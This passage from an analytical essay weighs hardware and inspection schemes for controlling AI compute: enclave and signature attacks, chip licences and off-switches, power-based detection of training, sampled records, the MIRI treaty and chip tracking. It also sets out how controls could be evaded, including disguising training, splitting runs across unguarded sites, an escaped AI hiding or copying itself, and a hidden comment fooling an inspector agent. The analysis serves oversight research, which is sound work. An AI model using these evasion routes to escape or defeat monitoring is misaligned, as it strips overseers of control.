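This is a reasonable answer for a bank renting from a large cloud company. The servers are in a guarded building, and the company would lose a great deal if customers learned that its staff were attaching devices to the memory. *TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. The answer is much less reassuring when the enclave is supposed to restrain the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many services that used enclaves so that nobody would have to trust the operator.

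### When the owner is the attacker

A rogue AI that exists only as software can't attach anything to a server. It would have to persuade or pay someone with access to the building, and the owner's ordinary security, such as cameras, locked racks and staff who know one another, could then stop the attempt. So the attacks of 2025 only partly weaken the case for start-up checks inside a company that wants them.

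Software attacks are a greater worry in that setting. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processor. The processor went on sale in 2021, but the result means that an owner can't assume every attack on a root of trust requires physical access.

A company or government that secretly trains a dangerous model on its own machines is much harder to stop. It has the building, the staff and as much time as it likes. It can buy spare servers to practise on and turn away visitors while it works, and the verifier has no guard at the door.

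Chuang and colleagues could use a leaked key to sign false reports on any processor, so an owner with 10,000 servers might break into one and forge reports for the rest. A verifier could detect this by keeping a list of all the processors and checking whether thousands of machines shared one identity. The owner would then have to extract a separate key from each server. At WireTap's 45 minutes per server, this would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for ten teams working around the clock. A government could do this, though the many people involved might reveal it.

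Some users of enclaves have started to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept a processor only if it is in a recognised cloud data centre, or only if its serial identity is on a list of processors known to be in secure places. The forum post on permissionless enclaves quotes similar advice from the WireTap paper, that networks should stop admitting arbitrary operators as trusted. These measures again depend on trusting whoever guards the building, so if the suspect owns it, someone else has to guard or inspect it.

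The other approach is to make tampering visible or useless. Petrie and Aarne propose putting each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small processor that checks how the chip is used. A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage when someone opens it. If inspectors visit, this is enough to verify an owner's past behaviour, because an owner can't open thousands of enclosures without leaving traces. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get at the keys or bypass the rules. Promises about future behaviour require this second, stronger kind, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly won't care about leaving traces.

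No such enclosure is standard on AI chips today. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checking hardware would replace the others in leading AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Checking hardware could be added to existing chips faster, but it would probably be easier to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering as an open research problem, particularly when the attacker has a state's resources. They also discuss chips that don't run without a licence, which would depend on the same protection.

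So a manufacturer could install a guard AI on every new machine, as permanent occupation against an owner's will would require, and might still not know whether the guard was working. The owner could produce perfect reports while running something else. A more intelligent guard would not solve this, because it would get all its information through hardware that the owner controls.

### If the signatures fail

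Most of these checks depend on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the signer and hasn't been changed. The manufacturer signs its firmware this way, and the device uses a stored public key to check firmware before accepting it. The security chip also signs its attestation reports. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could write firmware that Secure Boot would accept. Forging a chip's signature would let them produce false reports without going near the machine.

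On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with the most critical systems switching earlier.

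Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. British officials learned of the discovery through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

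Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery weakens the signatures in any particular AI chip. But it gives owners reason to be less confident in a permanent root of trust. If two companies' models found such weaknesses separately, a rogue AI of similar ability might find them too. The need for physical access is the main thing that protects enclaves from a rogue AI at present, and a forged signature would remove that need.

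*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) relays the NSA's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Owners may have to replace the equipment. The agency therefore advises buyers to insist on quantum-resistant algorithms at the time of purchase, which for AI clusters means before the racks leave the factory. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use these algorithms from 1 January 2027. This requirement does not apply to ordinary companies buying AI servers.

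The newer standards may not last either. Otto also reports that Anthropic published separate work that week that weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said this did not break them in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system depended on.

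Security officials increasingly recommend building systems whose owners can replace the cryptography quickly. That advice is hard to apply to a root of trust, which is useful partly because nobody can alter it. If the owner can replace the public key a machine uses to verify its firmware, an intruder may be able to replace it too. A manufacturer could instead require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. The NSA's list of approved algorithms already includes firmware signatures that depend only on hash functions, and one of these could serve as the second signature.

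An owner can also check firmware without using signatures. A technician takes a few servers at random from each delivery, reads the firmware directly from the memory chip that stores it, and compares it byte by byte with a copy that the manufacturer delivered separately. This is too slow to do for every machine, but if an intruder has altered 5% of a delivery of 1,000 servers, checking 60 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered server.

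## Chip licences, off-switches and inspections

Once a machine has passed its start-up checks, something still has to limit what it runs. The main alternative to a resident AI is a set of fixed rules that hardware and people enforce. A chip might need a new licence every few days to keep working, or inspectors might re-run a sample of its recent jobs. Researchers designed most of these schemes for agreements between rival states, so they assumed that the owner might cheat.

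*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares a system of chip licences and inspections to taxation. A tax code sets the rates, employers withhold payroll tax before paying staff, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Chip licences correspond to withholding and inspections to auditing. The paper recommends both as parts of a global "pause button" for very large training runs, but says that some of the parts requiring new hardware are not ready.

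### A second processor beside each chip

Petrie and Aarne propose fitting each AI chip with a secure enclosure and a checking processor, a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the checking processor the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through it.

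The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip has done. If thousands of chips trained a model together, their guarantee processors could pool their counts and certify that the training took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Guarantee processors could also enforce rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, or a requirement to test a model regularly during training and stop if it scores too high on some dangerous ability. A developer could defeat the testing rule by training the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

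The guarantees are "flexible" because an authorised update can change the rules. The chip could refuse to work unless it received an update regularly, for example every three months, so an owner could not keep running an old version with a known flaw. The designers separated the tamper-response circuit from the guarantee processor so that nobody could disable a chip by triggering the circuit remotely.

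The quicker but less secure version fits existing chips. For this version, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an outside company could replace a part that servers already have, such as the network card, which handles data going to other machines. New firmware would be quicker still, but an attacker can sometimes get past a firmware signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding 1–2% to the cost of a data centre would be acceptable in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from top leaders.

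FlexHEGs were meant to be ready for large data centres by 2027, which now looks unlikely. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and put on-chip counting of operations among those that still need research and lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Ansari also found nothing published on how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to go through a guarantee processor.

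### Petrie's off-switch

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025 does much less than a flexHEG and would be harder to remove. Its thousands of licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, sit all over the AI chip. Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on, and tops it up as follows:

1. The block generates a large random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
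2. An authoriser, such as a regulator, uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

Each operation the block permits then uses up one unit of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work until it receives another licence.

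To turn a chip off, the authoriser only has to stop issuing licences for it. It doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which a thief could block by disconnecting the chip. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

As in attestation, the random number prevents a licence from being reused. Without it, one valid licence would unlock the chip for ever. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences per block per day, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Because the random number is 128 bits long, a new one would then have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any number already licensed.

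The repetition protects against physical attack. A well-equipped laboratory could defeat a single lock by cutting its wires or making it skip a check. Petrie therefore gives each block a small piece of essential work, such as steering data left or right according to the first digit of its address. Destroying a block also destroys the steering, so an attacker who wants to use the chip must defeat most of the blocks one by one without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022.

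Repetition doesn't help if every block has the same flaw. The main design relies on elliptic-curve signatures, a common type that a large quantum computer could forge, and nobody can replace a public key wired into the circuit. Petrie suggests mixing in other kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. In that version, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and the random number determines which 50 the licence must state. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits, or about 25 of any 50 requested. Guessing the other 25 could take 2^25 attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one a second. Mixing kinds of block looks more valuable since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in unnamed cryptographic algorithms in December 2026.

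The authoriser's secret key is a weak point that adding more blocks cannot protect. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign together.

An ordinary licence also permits a certain number of operations, whatever their purpose. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or jobs. Until then, the authoriser needs another way to find out what the chips are doing before it renews the licence.

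### Telling training from inference

A meter on the power cable can detect the difference between large training runs and inference. During training, the chips calculate together, exchange their results, and calculate again, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing. The operator can falsify a chip's own readings, but has much less control over a meter that someone else owns and guards.

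In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a graphics chip's power cables and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and some still worked.

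*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a way to detect prohibited training without needing examples of cheating. The researchers recorded a chip's supply current while the chip did permitted work, either idling or running finished models, and built a detector that flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of prohibited training, including training hidden by five different tricks. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording permitted work, the detector learns to treat training as normal and can then miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

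Inspectors are more likely to get one meter for a rack or a building than a probe on every chip. At that distance the signal is weaker, and its rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) borrowed a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch wanders. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would still produce about three false alarms a day, so they set a stricter standard for longer monitoring.

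They also tested eight ways of hiding. Only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts, beat the detector. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this method also needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result, so a secret run that should take 10 days would take between 19 and 37 days on the same chips.

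Ansari noted in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported some, but their data came from a simulated data centre, and they warn that other programs with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. Inspectors also can't use a power meter to tell one training run from another, so they need records of the computation itself to know which model the chips are running.

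### Committed records and random samples

The system Cankaya has sketched for rival states collects those records with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. The simplest tap for optical cables is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light goes each way, and either side can check the tap with a microscope. A small circuit turns each group of messages into a hash and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the original data. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, so the owner's secrets are safe, but if the owner changes the data, it will no longer match the hash.

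Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer room on the site, where machines repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the owner claimed that an approved model wrote an answer, running that model on the same question should produce the same answer.

Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors have to allow small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that even 0.1 bits hidden in each word-fragment would let a cluster of 200,000 chips smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. But Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference repeats bit for bit if the owner records details such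 as the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once. Software could even imitate the original chip on different hardware. With those records, inspectors would have little reason to allow small differences.

A commenter on the system sketch accepted this for inference but argued that training is harder to check, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and a spot check would have no starting point. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for catching fraud in published research, offers a way round this. The researcher saves copies of the model's weights throughout the run and commits to their hashes. A random number generated after that commitment determines which short segments to check. The checker loads the weights from the start of a segment, repeats a few steps, and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. The match is only approximate, which leaves some room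 for cheating.

Random checks work because a large fraud leaves many false records. If a fraction *q* of the records is false, each check has a 1 − *q* chance of landing on an honest one. The chance that *n* checks all land on honest records is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose a cluster produces 10 million records a day, and the owner disguises a secret training run as 10,000 ordinary customer requests. The proportion of false records, *q*, is then 0.001. If the inspector checks 1,000 records, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. It rises to 95% with 3,000 checks, or 1,000 a day for three days. A cluster with 10 billion records and the same proportion of false ones would need no more checks.

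Sampling is much less likely to catch a small offence. If only 10 of the 10 million records were false, the formula gives 3,000 checks a 0.3% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting a training run that lasts for weeks, but it would almost certainly miss a single session in which an AI copied itself to another company's servers.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a hardware fault spoils one honest record in 1,000, then 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A commenter warned that a cheat could exploit this by keeping violations rare enough to look like ordinary errors, until the inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya agrees that the two sides would need to test the system for typical errors and decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch, but has not worked out the procedure.

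The formula also doesn't cover work that produced no record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts taps only on the links to the outside world, so the taps can stop the owner from sending out a secretly trained model but not from training it. A model that worked inside the same building might need to send out very little. Taps on the links between chips would help, but those links carry far more data.

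These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Most advanced stage reported |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG guarantee processor and enclosure | Design |
| Embedded off-switch | Design |
| Current probe on one chip | Laboratory tests on real chips |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Tests on simulated data |
| Network taps | In use at stock exchanges; the version for rival states is a design |
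| Exact re-running of inference | Working demonstration |
| Resident human inspectors | In use at nuclear power plants |

### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that relies mostly on the methods in the lower half of that table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

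The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23 operations.

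Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, but a single NVL72 rack would be well over the limit. The drafters chose this limit partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

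New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. Standing occupation is meant to cover the same period, but with an AI instead of inspectors and paperwork. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers at least every 90 days.

At the declared sites, the coalition could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared jobs. If it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The drafters point out that two government inspectors already work permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. They would also like to use on-chip mechanisms, but they expect that owners could get round the current ones, and think better ones need two to five more years of work.

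A limit on operations also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations in a little over four years would match a run of 10^24 today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which may be its most controversial part. The drafters acknowledged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such an agreement.

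### The Chip Security Act

American legislators are considering a much more modest measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Any one of several mechanisms would be enough, including location checks or periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand.

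The strictest option makes the chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a reply signed with the chip's secret key comes back within four thousandths, the signal can have travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A chip in the wrong country can delay its reply but can't send it faster than light. However, the check depends on the key staying in the chip, and researchers extracted keys of this kind from server processors in 2025.

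The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

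In early December 2026 the Act was still a bill. Its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, so some chip measures have a better chance than before. Even if the Act passes, it will help to establish only where exported chips are, not what they are running.

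### Compared with a resident AI

An off-switch that relies on licences expiring can be too slow to stop a large cluster. 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, by the MIRI drafters' figures. If those chips held three-day licences, a rogue training run could pass the treaty's limit before the licences ran out, even if the authoriser learned of it at once. Licences lasting a few hours would solve this, but a short network failure would stop everyone's legitimate work. A resident AI could halt the run within seconds of recognising it. An ordinary program connected to a power meter and a switch could do the same after collecting a few minutes of readings, so the AI is faster only when that program can't recognise the problem.

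When the danger lies in the purpose of the work, attestation, off-switches and power meters can't reveal it, because they don't show what a model is learning to do. Cankaya's system allows for an AI to judge this, through "inspector agents", language models that examine the sampled records and decide whether the owner has broken a rule.

The simpler devices are much easier to audit than a language model. Cankaya describes a prototype circuit that checks another processor's results before they leave the machine. Its design is 3,543 lines long, so a few engineers could read all of it. Nobody can determine what a language model will do in every case by reading its billions of weights.

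A resident AI can also be attacked in more ways than fixed hardware, because it has to interpret what users submit. Someone could hide an instruction to approve the job in a code comment. A network tap hashes the same comment without interpreting it. Fixed hardware also has weak points, especially the signing keys, but there are fewer of them and the designers know where they are.

An inspector agent in a sealed room avoids many of these problems. It sees only the records that the random draw selected, and has no control over the cluster. In one existing design, it can answer only true, false, unsure or error. If a hidden instruction fools it, it may clear a bad record, but it can't shut anything down or let anyone in. The owner also has to keep the records, so inspectors can re-examine them when a better model is available, whereas an AI running on the cluster would have to decide immediately.

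Most of the work needs no AI. Simple devices can count operations, check licences, locate chips and match records, and small statistical models can tell training from inference. People could judge the purpose of sampled jobs. Reviewing 3,000 records a day, at half an hour each, would take about 190 experts for each large cluster, which is expensive but affordable for governments at a few sites. No human staff could read all 10 million records, so understanding everything that a cluster does would require AI.

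The strongest case for that is an approved model doing something harmful during inference, such as breaking into another company's network. The licence is valid, the power readings look normal, and a random sample would probably miss the few records that matter. Scher and colleagues think such misuse is much harder to check for than the training of a new model. Many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. This monitoring usually covers requests made through the company's own service. An intruder who loaded a different model directly onto the chips would bypass it, leaving the owner to rely on a simpler gate that refuses any weights not on an approved list.

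## Which hardware an occupier would miss

A guard that arrives with new hardware misses every chip that somebody bought earlier, and there are a great many of those.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s and had about 16 million running. The total had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. The count covers the main designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of the individual estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

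The figures for 2026 are rougher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 giant data centres accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the deployed total. That implies about 44 million worldwide, or fewer if the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Growth figures are roughly consistent with this. Customers added about 13 million in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, customers would add about 33 million in 2026 and end the year with about 53 million.

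### If only new chips have a guard

Suppose that from January 2027 every new AI chip comes with a working guard, and nobody adds one to the old chips. If the total stock of chips doubled every year, the unguarded share would fall to half after one year and a quarter after two. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the unguarded share after *t* years is 1/*g*^*t*.

The stock has recently grown faster than that. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over that year. If that rate continued, the unguarded share would be 38% after one year and 15% after two.

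But chips equivalent to 53 million H100s would still be unguarded, and they could train more models than before. The MIRI treaty proposal cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold a year. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train nine times as many models of that level.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run of that size needs about 160,000 chips.

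| Years after guarding begins | World stock (millions) | Unguarded chips (millions) | Unguarded share | Chips needed to match Grok 4 in 90 days | Such runs the unguarded chips could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 100% | 160,000 | 330 |
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 38% | 54,000 | 990 |
| 2 | 358 | 53 | 15% | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 932 | 53 | 6% | 6,000 | 8,900 |

To prevent even one such rogue training run, a guard could miss at most 0.3% of the world's chips today and 0.005% in two years. The required coverage rises faster than the actual coverage.

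People have been using Grok 4 since 2025, so preventing another model like it would achieve nothing. A more relevant case might be a dangerous model that takes 100 times as much computation to train. Training it today would take 16 million chips, probably more than any single owner has. After three years of threefold improvement each year, it would take about 600,000.

If an AI is dangerous only when it is far ahead of everyone else's, the share of chips an occupier misses matters more than the number. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing used in leading training runs is growing about fivefold a year. In two years the leaders would use 25 times as much computing, with methods nine times as efficient, so a model trained on a few of the old chips would probably be far behind. But some abilities, such as designing a pathogen, may be dangerous however good everyone else's AI is, and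 guarding only new chips does very little to stop an AI from gaining them on old chips.

The threefold rate is an average, and some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so the old chips may gain less than the table suggests. They will also wear out, but even if half failed within three years, a 27-fold improvement in methods would let the rest train more than 13 times as many models of a given level as the whole stock can now.

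A guard built into one generation of chips would spread more slowly than assumed in the table, because manufacturers keep selling older designs. Epoch AI found that a generation of NVIDIA chips typically takes about four years from its launch to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power.

The cost of running models has fallen much faster, but that decline doesn't belong in this calculation. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that comes from cheaper chips, and some from small models that learned from the answers of large ones, which someone first had to train.

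Running costs do matter for an escaped AI that only has to keep itself going. The old, unguarded chips' share of the world's capacity for running AI agents shrinks faster. Li found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, using an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. If that growth continued, the old chips would provide about 5% of the capacity after two years.

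### Willing owners and unwilling ones

Willing owners can also guard their old machines by adding the guard to the image on the provisioning server and restarting them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle could cover most of the world's stock this way. They owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If they still own that share, guarding all of it would immediately cut the unguarded share to 29%. Guarding only new chips would take about 16 months to reach the same level.

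The machines are also concentrated at a small number of sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites.

Over a few years, a guard's coverage depends much more on who refuses it than on how many old chips there are. If those five companies went on buying 71% of new chips and no other buyer accepted a guard, the number of unguarded chips would grow from about 15 million to 40 million in one year and 104 million in two. That is about twice as many chips as the whole world has now, and the unguarded share would never fall below 29%.

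A law could force some of those who refuse a guard to accept one. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American law could reach most of it, but covering the rest would require the consent of other governments or a guard that the manufacturer installed before export.

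### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations of chips that left the legitimate supply chain, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each sells, and gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10–80% with a middle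 value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but its method borrows from CNAS's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

The largest known smuggling case involves servers from the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion worth as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the accused allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits.

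Penalties are small by comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. More than half came from one case about chipmaking equipment.

The new owner of a smuggled chip could easily remove a guard that exists only in the original owner's software by installing a different image. A guard in the firmware would stay on the chip, but the new owner would have as much time as they liked to attack it. A switch that turned the chip off unless it received regular licences would work better, provided the licence issuer knew which chips had gone missing. Dummy equipment can pass a count of servers but can't sign an attestation report, so regular signed checks could expose a missing chip sooner than an annual visit.

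The 660,000 smuggled chips belong to many different buyers. Vendors told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and in one case 2,000. If the chips were all in one place, they could match Grok 4's training run in about three weeks, but anyone who wanted most of them for a single run would have to buy out the other owners or connect machines in many places.

China also makes chips that no American company can guard. The Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about its output. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

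Even these small shares amount to many chips. If NVIDIA supplies 60% of the 33 million H100-equivalents added in 2026, then 4% of its output is about 800,000, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. A Chinese government that refused to take part would probably not overtake the leading American companies with those chips, but it could still train dangerous models.

### Training across many sites

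Someone with scattered chips can still train a large model if the chips can work together at a distance. This is difficult because links between sites are usually much slower than those inside a cluster.

For a model with 72 billion weights and updates of two bytes per weight, each exchange is 144 GB and takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sites that exchanged updates after every step, as the chips in a cluster do, would spend 99% of their time waiting.

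DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, greatly reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, such as 500. The sites then combine their changes, and all continue training from the same new version. In the example, 500 steps take 83 minutes and the exchange takes 19, so the sites spend less than a fifth of the time waiting. Compressing the updates shortens the wait further.

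Public training runs over the open internet have so far been small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. In March 2026 a project called Templar described Covenant-72B, the largest such run at that point. Its 72 billion weights and roughly 1.1 trillion word fragments of training text imply about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is half the limit in the MIRI treaty and a thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

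Companies with their own fast cables can train models across sites much more effectively. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. A developer that isn't hiding its training also has less need to split it between sites, because the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

A secret trainer with 160,000 chips could put 160 at each of 1,000 sites. A guard at one site would see only a modest training job, and the trainer would choose sites without guards anyway. Today this would be a very large and conspicuous project. After three years of threefold improvements each year, the same result would take 6,000 chips, or 38 sites of that size, which would be much easier to hide.

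A rogue AI would find it harder to gather enough machines, because it would have to steal them. If it needed 10,000 machines for a 90-day training run, and each machine's owner had a 0.1% chance per day of noticing something wrong, owners would notice about 900 times before the run ended. Somebody would probably investigate well before then. An AI hiding on one machine for 90 days would have about a 9% chance of being noticed.

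Gaming cards are also available, but Epoch AI's totals leave them out because they cover only dedicated AI chips. A card with 24 GB of memory could train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights at the usual 16 bytes per weight. Training across thousands of such cards over home internet connections would be slow, so they are a poor resource for rogue training. Routers and cameras are useless for it. But running an AI that is already trained takes much less hardware than training one.

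### Copying needs no training run

An AI can copy itself to another machine without training anything, as long as the machine has enough memory for its weights and there is enough time to transfer them. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 13.5 GB. It would fit on that gaming card and transfer in under two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

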